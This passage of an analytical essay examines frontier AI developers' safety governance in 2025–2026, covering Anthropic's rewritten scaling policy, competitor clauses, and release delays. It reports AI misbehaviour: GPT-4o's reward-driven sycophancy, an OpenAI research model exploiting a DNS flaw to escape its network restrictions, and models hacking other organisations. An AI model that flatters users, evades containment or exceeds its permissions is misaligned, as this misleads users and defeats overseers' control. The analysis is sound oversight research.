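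In its public decisions, Anthropic was more cautious about thresholds for which it had safeguards ready, which fits his account but does not prove it. The staff survey on automated research is a weaker example of the pressure he describes, because a positive finding would not have required a pause.

Karnofsky's remedy is to make it easier for staff to report danger honestly. Staff writing a Risk Report only have to describe the danger, and can do so more frankly if no drastic consequence follows. This is plausible, but it also makes the findings matter less, because a frank report that a model is dangerous protects people only if somebody acts on it. Pressure to play down the danger would also remain, since an alarming report could still attract regulators and worry customers and investors. As aysja pointed out, the conflict between safety and commercial success will probably grow as models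 become more powerful.

The other remedy is to keep the consequence of crossing a threshold but have an independent assessor, who has less reason to avoid an unwelcome finding, judge whether it has been crossed. Karnofsky explains that Anthropic was reluctant to depend on external reviewers so soon because access to private information would give them great credibility, and the company would have little recourse if they judged unfairly. He adds that suitable reviewers are scarce, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in the small field of AI safety and may donate to the organisations that would do the reviewing. He wanted external review as soon as possible, but admitted that the threshold for requiring it should ideally come somewhat earlier and that his team had been short of time to refine it.

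### Whether it had ever been a commitment

Many critics cared more about the broken promise than the content of the new policy. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to announce the change before it needed to break the old rule, but should still face consequences for making promises it was not going to keep. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic should never have published it.

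Habryka mainly objects that a company has not committed itself to stopping under certain conditions if it can change those conditions when they arise. He compares such a company to a website that promises never to share private messages and then uses a clause that lets it change its privacy policy. Pointing out that the clause had always been there would not satisfy a user who complained.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Karnofsky had always seen the first version as a draft and was frustrated that people treated it as sacred. He thinks revising it should be somewhat difficult, but he wants critics to ask whether a revision is good rather than assume that any loosening is bad. He also denies that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, since this rewrite took a year of effort. That is a reasonable point about major changes, but in 2025 Anthropic narrowed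 the security standard in a version of the policy that was only six weeks old.

Both sides are partly right, because a promise may still constrain someone who can revise it. Mowshowitz argues that the old policy could be enforced only by people getting angry when Anthropic broke it. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants apparently kept to their ratings for a similar reason. If critics had accepted every revision on its merits, as Karnofsky would like, they would have removed the main deterrent to revising the policy.

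Critics also say that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. The best written evidence is an older exchange, reproduced by Mowshowitz, in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted Anthropic's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", and called such criticism lazy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said that he had only been describing what the text required at the time, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change it. His words can be read that way, but they could easily have misled a reader who wanted to know what Anthropic would really do.

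Habryka says that Anthropic employees also told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. These conversations were private, so outsiders cannot check his account. But Thomas conceded much of the point, writing that the early text and many employees' statements had presented a far more ironclad view than Anthropic now took, and that this deserved criticism, including of himself.

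The evidence that Anthropic gave a misleading impression is stronger than the evidence for any particular claim that someone relied on the promise and was harmed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment and expected that staff had sometimes used it against critics, but doubted the point about regulation. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such complaints but had seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

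The timing also counts against Anthropic. According to Thomas, many staff could see early discussion of something like the new policy in January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published version 2.2, which it still described as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Employees knew for a year that the promise was in doubt, while people outside were relying on the published text. However, a company may reasonably discuss a change before deciding on it, and Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved this one only very recently.

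Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They considered three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used its competitor clause when a pause was due, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone, explain why, and publish more about its models. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they also expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release unacceptably risky models, and feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra transparency.

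Their comparison assumes that Anthropic would have abandoned the promise under pressure anyway. That is probably correct, but a promise that would eventually fail can still delay a release or get a safeguard built first. Anthropic credits the old policy with this effect at ASL-3. Williams and Freund also suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability.

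Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, liked the new reports but worried that without thresholds that could stop development outright, danger might rise gradually with no single moment to cause alarm. NASA's managers similarly accepted O-ring damage as it grew slightly worse from flight to flight.

### Rivals as a reason to proceed

The competitor's exception predates 2026. METR recommended one in 2023, and Karnofsky reproduces METR's wording. Anthropic's first policy contained a very narrow version. Williams and Freund report that it applied in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless scaling and AI could help stop it. In the second version of its policy, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any developer that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted its own clause in April 2025.

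| Provision | When it applies | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Others' scaling is unacceptably risky, and the developer has exhausted other ways to prevent the danger | Tell its employees, its board and governments that it is using the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe; keep working for limits on everyone |
| Anthropic, version 2 | A rival passes or is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so that Anthropic would add little risk | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models; press the US government to regulate |
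| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival proceeds without similar safeguards | Rigorously confirm this; judge that relaxing does not meaningfully increase overall risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic relies partly on rivals' risks to justify going ahead | Compare itself with rivals and report its advocacy; obtain approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

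METR's conditions are the most demanding, because few executives would want to tell a government that their own work is no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too strong, since a company in the grey zone could not honestly say that the danger was immediate. Of the four, only OpenAI's clause requires the company to remain safer than the rival it is responding to. Version 3.0 has the strongest internal check. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve a Risk Report by themselves, but not if the argument depends heavily on what rivals are doing.

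The largest change is to Anthropic's starting requirements. Under the old clause, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could lower them if others did not match them. It now begins with weaker requirements and will adopt stricter ones if others do or if it has a clear lead. In a race between careful and careless companies, both versions may lead to the same release. But under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to invoke the clause to lower its requirements and defend that decision, which it no longer has to do because the requirements start out weaker.

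All these provisions depend on an argument about marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what already exists. Each company can be right that it adds little, even when the companies' combined actions are disastrous. If a terrorist needs only one poorly guarded model and four developers have already released one, a fifth adds almost nothing to the danger, and each of the five could say the same about itself. Yet the danger would not exist if all of them had held back. Anthropic recognises this problem and recommends regulation to solve it. But until regulation exists, a company can use the argument to justify nearly any release that follows a similar one by another company.

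Applying a competitor clause properly also requires knowledge that companies seldom have. Karnofsky writes that it is very hard to know the state of competitors' safeguards, or even what their internal models can do. He gives this as a reason Anthropic should not promise to match rivals in every case. It is an equally good reason to doubt a company's claim that its rivals are careless, particularly if the company benefits from believing it.

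No developer is publicly known to have formally invoked a competitor clause. Anthropic amended its rule before it needed an exception. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. OpenAI justified the release of Astra by saying that its safeguards were sufficient, not that a rival's were worse.

A later report leaves a little doubt. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relays a Financial Times report of November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market listing. Critics were then accusing the company of racing towards AI that can build itself, so the activated part may have been the threshold for automated research, but this is a guess based on weak evidence.

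Karnofsky had considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use its clause. He decided against it because staff would have had two conflicting plans. He also expected that nobody would be alarmed when Anthropic used the clause, and that other developers would then learn they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Amending the policy early does look more principled, but it also meant that Anthropic never had to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was going ahead with a particular model without the safeguards it had once considered necessary.

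### The policy after the promise

Anthropic has kept revising the policy since February. Version 3.2, dated 29 April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This partly answers the complaint that the company would be assessing its own work, though by August the Trust had not requested a review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated 8 July, still includes the appendix on competitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists further updates to the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. Karnofsky wanted frequent revision, and Anthropic records each new version in public, but outsiders now have to compare several texts a year to see what the company still promises.

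The roadmap gives some early evidence on whether goals can motivate staff without the threat of a pause. In February, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks in its defences against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Its deadline was January 2027, and it was only moderately confident of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared its results with those of outsiders over about five months, and completed the goal on 6 October. By April, the company had also launched the security research projects it had promised.

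This supports Karnofsky's view that staff will work towards a difficult public target even if missing it would not stop a release. However, Anthropic both chose the goals and judged whether it had met them. Launching a research project is also much easier than achieving the security it is meant to explore. The roadmap shows that the company can still build safeguards on schedule, but not what it would do if a model were ready before its safeguards.

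In a second post, Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and concluded that outsiders now had to decide whether they trusted Anthropic's leaders. He expected them to go ahead with almost any release, and promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time when doing so really hurt the company. On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, its chief executive announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

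## Releases delayed or approved without a threshold

Anthropic no longer had a general promise to pause when it held back its new models in November 2026. That decision, like several others that year, seems to show that a developer can restrain itself by judgement alone. But OpenAI also relied on judgement in April 2025, when it launched a ChatGPT update despite the unease of some of its testers and had to withdraw it within days.

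### An update that flattered its users

The update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

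OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the likely cause of the flattery. In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, called reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

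A small shift in weights can be enough. Suppose that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. (These numbers are invented.)

Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said it "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published principles for its models discourage it.

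OpenAI weighed good numbers against a vague unease about the update and launched it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn those ratings. The training that made the model flatter people would therefore also tend to improve its results in the trial.

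It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and it did not report in its review how often testers had been uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If that had happened often, OpenAI had some reason to discount their concerns. Still, it had two conflicting kinds of evidence and no agreed way to weigh them, and it gave more weight to the kind that favoured the launch. Participants in the hiring experiments did the same with education and experience.

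A stricter pass mark on the existing tests would not have helped, because the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI had used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to stop releases. NASA's launch criteria similarly contained no limit on the temperature of the joint that failed.

OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. This rule protects testers' judgement, because they no longer need a number to stop a launch. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or who decides whether an objection is serious, so managers who want to launch can still dismiss objections as minor.

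The mistake was also unusually easy to correct. Hundreds of millions of people could see the problem, and OpenAI restored the old version in about a day. A developer can learn by trial and error from failures like this one, but not from a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon.

### Claude Mythos and the price of waiting

Developers also used judgement to hold models back. Each decision below had some connection to a published rule, but usually a loose one.

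| Decision in 2026 | Main reason reported | Closest published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos Preview from general release | Ability to hack | None on cyber capabilities as of early February |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A model got past its network restrictions | Critical models need sufficient safeguards during development |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | No release of a High model until risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
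| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Weak defences against misuse | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever rivals do |
| Anthropic delays the training of its next model | Time to improve security and alignment | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals |

Anthropic revealed Mythos in April but did not release a version to the public until June (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). In the meantime, it gave access to people who defend computer systems through a programme called Project Glasswing, which let them look for flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

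Anthropic probably held back Mythos on its own judgement and not because its policy required it, though the public evidence does not rule out a requirement. When the company released Opus 4.6 in February, its policy had no threshold for cyber capabilities. Version 3.0 of the policy did keep a narrow duty to delay if Anthropic had a clear lead, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that it did have a lead. But that duty concerns automated AI research, whereas the public concern about Mythos was hacking.

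Mythos is also the best evidence that judgement can restrain a developer even when restraint puts it at a disadvantage. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, reports that in October Amodei put the wait at four months and thought it had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of its lead. Anthropic also made the decision before the first of that year's well-known breaches by AI models became public in July, so it was not reacting to them.

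However, Anthropic had other reasons to wait. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* quotes the company as saying that the model was "very expensive" to serve and that it wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. The forum post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* considers whether the restriction was a publicity stunt before Anthropic's stock market listing, and concludes that real concern was the main motive. Concern, cost and publicity may all have played a part. A developer gives up less by waiting if its model is too expensive to sell widely, so this case does not show what Anthropic would have done with a model that was cheap to serve.

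### OpenAI's two stops in September

On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The model got past its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to a summary of the company's November account on IT Home, a Chinese technology site. OpenAI had already paused some work in August.

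On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its first Critical model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

If OpenAI followed the procedure in its framework, the people with the largest stake in the launch made the final decision and still chose to wait. This counts against the view that such people will always find a reason to proceed. The delay also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, although KTVU does not connect the two.

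Whether the framework required either decision depends on what "sufficiently minimized" means. If a model gets past its network restrictions or exceeds its permissions, that is good evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. But the framework doesn't specify a result that would have settled the question, so OpenAI's leaders had to judge whether it gave them reason to stop. They could have described the DNS flaw as a minor fault that staff had already repaired, and resumed training the next day without breaking any precise rule.

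OpenAI also had strong selfish reasons to be careful. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations. If OpenAI had released a model that its own researchers distrusted and it had caused another breach, the company would have struggled to defend itself. Motivated reasoning, which normally favours a launch, may therefore have favoured a delay. This means the September decisions provide little evidence about how OpenAI would treat an equally worrying result when there had been no recent breaches.

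The pause does seem to have put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, cited that disadvantage when they proposed shared thresholds for the industry on 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One measure they suggested was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They had relied on their own judgement to restrain OpenAI, but now wanted a rule that would also apply to its rivals.

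### Three delays at Anthropic

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, described Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral. News reports conflated several of these measures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presented the six-week delay as a delay to a release. The Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI, and Eadicicco explain that the delay applied to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, which Anthropic moved from November to January.

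Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. Amodei wrote that the classifiers used to detect misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

The pause in releases is the closest of the three to a threshold decision. Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 safeguards whatever rivals do, and the classifiers are a central part of those safeguards. But Amodei explained the pause by citing what the company believes, and a belief about the right standard can change between launches. Anthropic would have committed itself more firmly if it had published the standard its classifiers had failed to meet.

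The training delay had no such trigger. Amodei said that no specific incident prompted it and that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to build computing systems that better protect its model weights. If Amodei is not satisfied with the progress by January, the delay will continue.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It still believes there was a delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. In the prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic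 had therefore made the decision at least five weeks before it became news, and investors first read about it as a risk to the business.

It is unclear how much the delay harmed Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the company was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community. Investors may have welcomed the caution, but the rise is hard to interpret because a major index provider was adding the stock that day, so funds that track its indexes had to buy it.

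Anthropic had also continued to release products, including new versions of its two leading models, Mythos and Fable, on 9 November. A long and painful pause would make Mowshowitz admit he was wrong about the company, but Anthropic has not made one so far.

Amodei offers a statement of intent in place of the old pause commitment. He believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, could find no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if he is wrong. This is a serious gap, because a person who reasons towards the conclusion he wants will not change his mind until the evidence is overwhelming, and Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in a grey zone where the evidence falls short of that.

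### The rules that came out of these decisions

Both companies turned some of what they had learned into new rules. On the day it halted GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration. Its recommendations included keeping tamper-proof records of what a model does and building alarms that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines did not cover internal use or public release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

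The staged safety reviews in OpenAI's November process filled that gap but had no published threshold for passing. IT Home's summary also describes a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This could limit the damage from a model still in training, but only if somebody notices the problem.

OpenAI has also brought in critics to examine some of its claims. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research, one of the four, has six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether anyone could detect a model reasoning about doing so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's earlier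 pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Under Anthropic's new, narrower rule, the company will not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. The rule addresses the same worry as the company's threshold for automated research. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI assistance.

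The rule's great advantage is that the waiting period applies regardless of the results of capability tests. Anthropic's tests for automated research were mostly saturated by the time of Opus 4.6, so the company had to rely on a survey of its staff. To verify the waiting period, an evaluator with access to the company's records could check when staff first used a model for research.

Anthropic still has some discretion under the rule. It has to decide which models advance the frontier, and it exempts work on alignment, security and safety, which is often hard to separate from capabilities research. A model that finds errors in training software, for instance, helps with both. Amodei also calls the rule an experiment, so the company could end it without appearing to break a promise.

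Two weeks is also very short. METR's review of the evidence on Opus 4.6 took about two months from its formal start to publication. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would separate the start of self-improvement from extremely powerful AI, in which case the rule would add only 84 days. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, which over six generations would add 12 to 18 months.

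Amodei wants the law to go further than a waiting period. He wrote that he was open to limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, but was more enthusiastic about blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. That threshold for pausing would be much like the one Anthropic dropped in February, but it would apply to every developer, and a government body could decide when a pause was due.

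### Doubts that outsiders never hear about

These cases are not a fair sample of what developers decide, because a company has good reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety but no reason to announce that it overrode its staff's doubts. We therefore cannot conclude that judgement usually works just because the cases include several restraints and only one bad approval.

Suppose that staff raise serious doubts about 20 models. The developer announces that it is delaying 4 of them and releases the other 16, one of which fails publicly. Outsiders then know of five decisions, four of them delays, and may think that the developer acts on serious doubts 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Outsiders can also underestimate the rate, because a developer may abandon or repair some models without telling anyone.

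The public learned that testers had been uneasy about the GPT-4o update only because it failed and OpenAI chose to publish a frank review. If the update had flattered users less, the decision to release it would have looked like a routine success. Google was less forthcoming. Its models broke into three companies in May 2026, and it disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

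Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in mid-February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei they were concerned that, without the right safeguards, the model could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic released the model, which it judged to be safely below its weapons threshold. The team may well have been satisfied by then, but most people who used the model did not know about the concerns.

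Harm from a bad approval can be just as hard to see. A model that gives useful advice to one patient criminal might leave no public trace for years, if ever, whereas sycophancy showed up in millions of conversations within a weekend. The bad approvals that come to light therefore tend to be those with quick, obvious effects, rather than those that catastrophic-risk thresholds are meant to prevent.

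Outside assessors could correct some of this bias if they could count the objections as well as examine the models. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how difficult that may be. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A tester's feeling that a model is slightly off, the only warning OpenAI had about GPT-4o, is the sort of evidence that exists mainly in conversation. A developer could make such doubts easier to verify by recording every objection from its safety staff before each launch, with its decision and reasons, and letting the assessors publish the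 totals.
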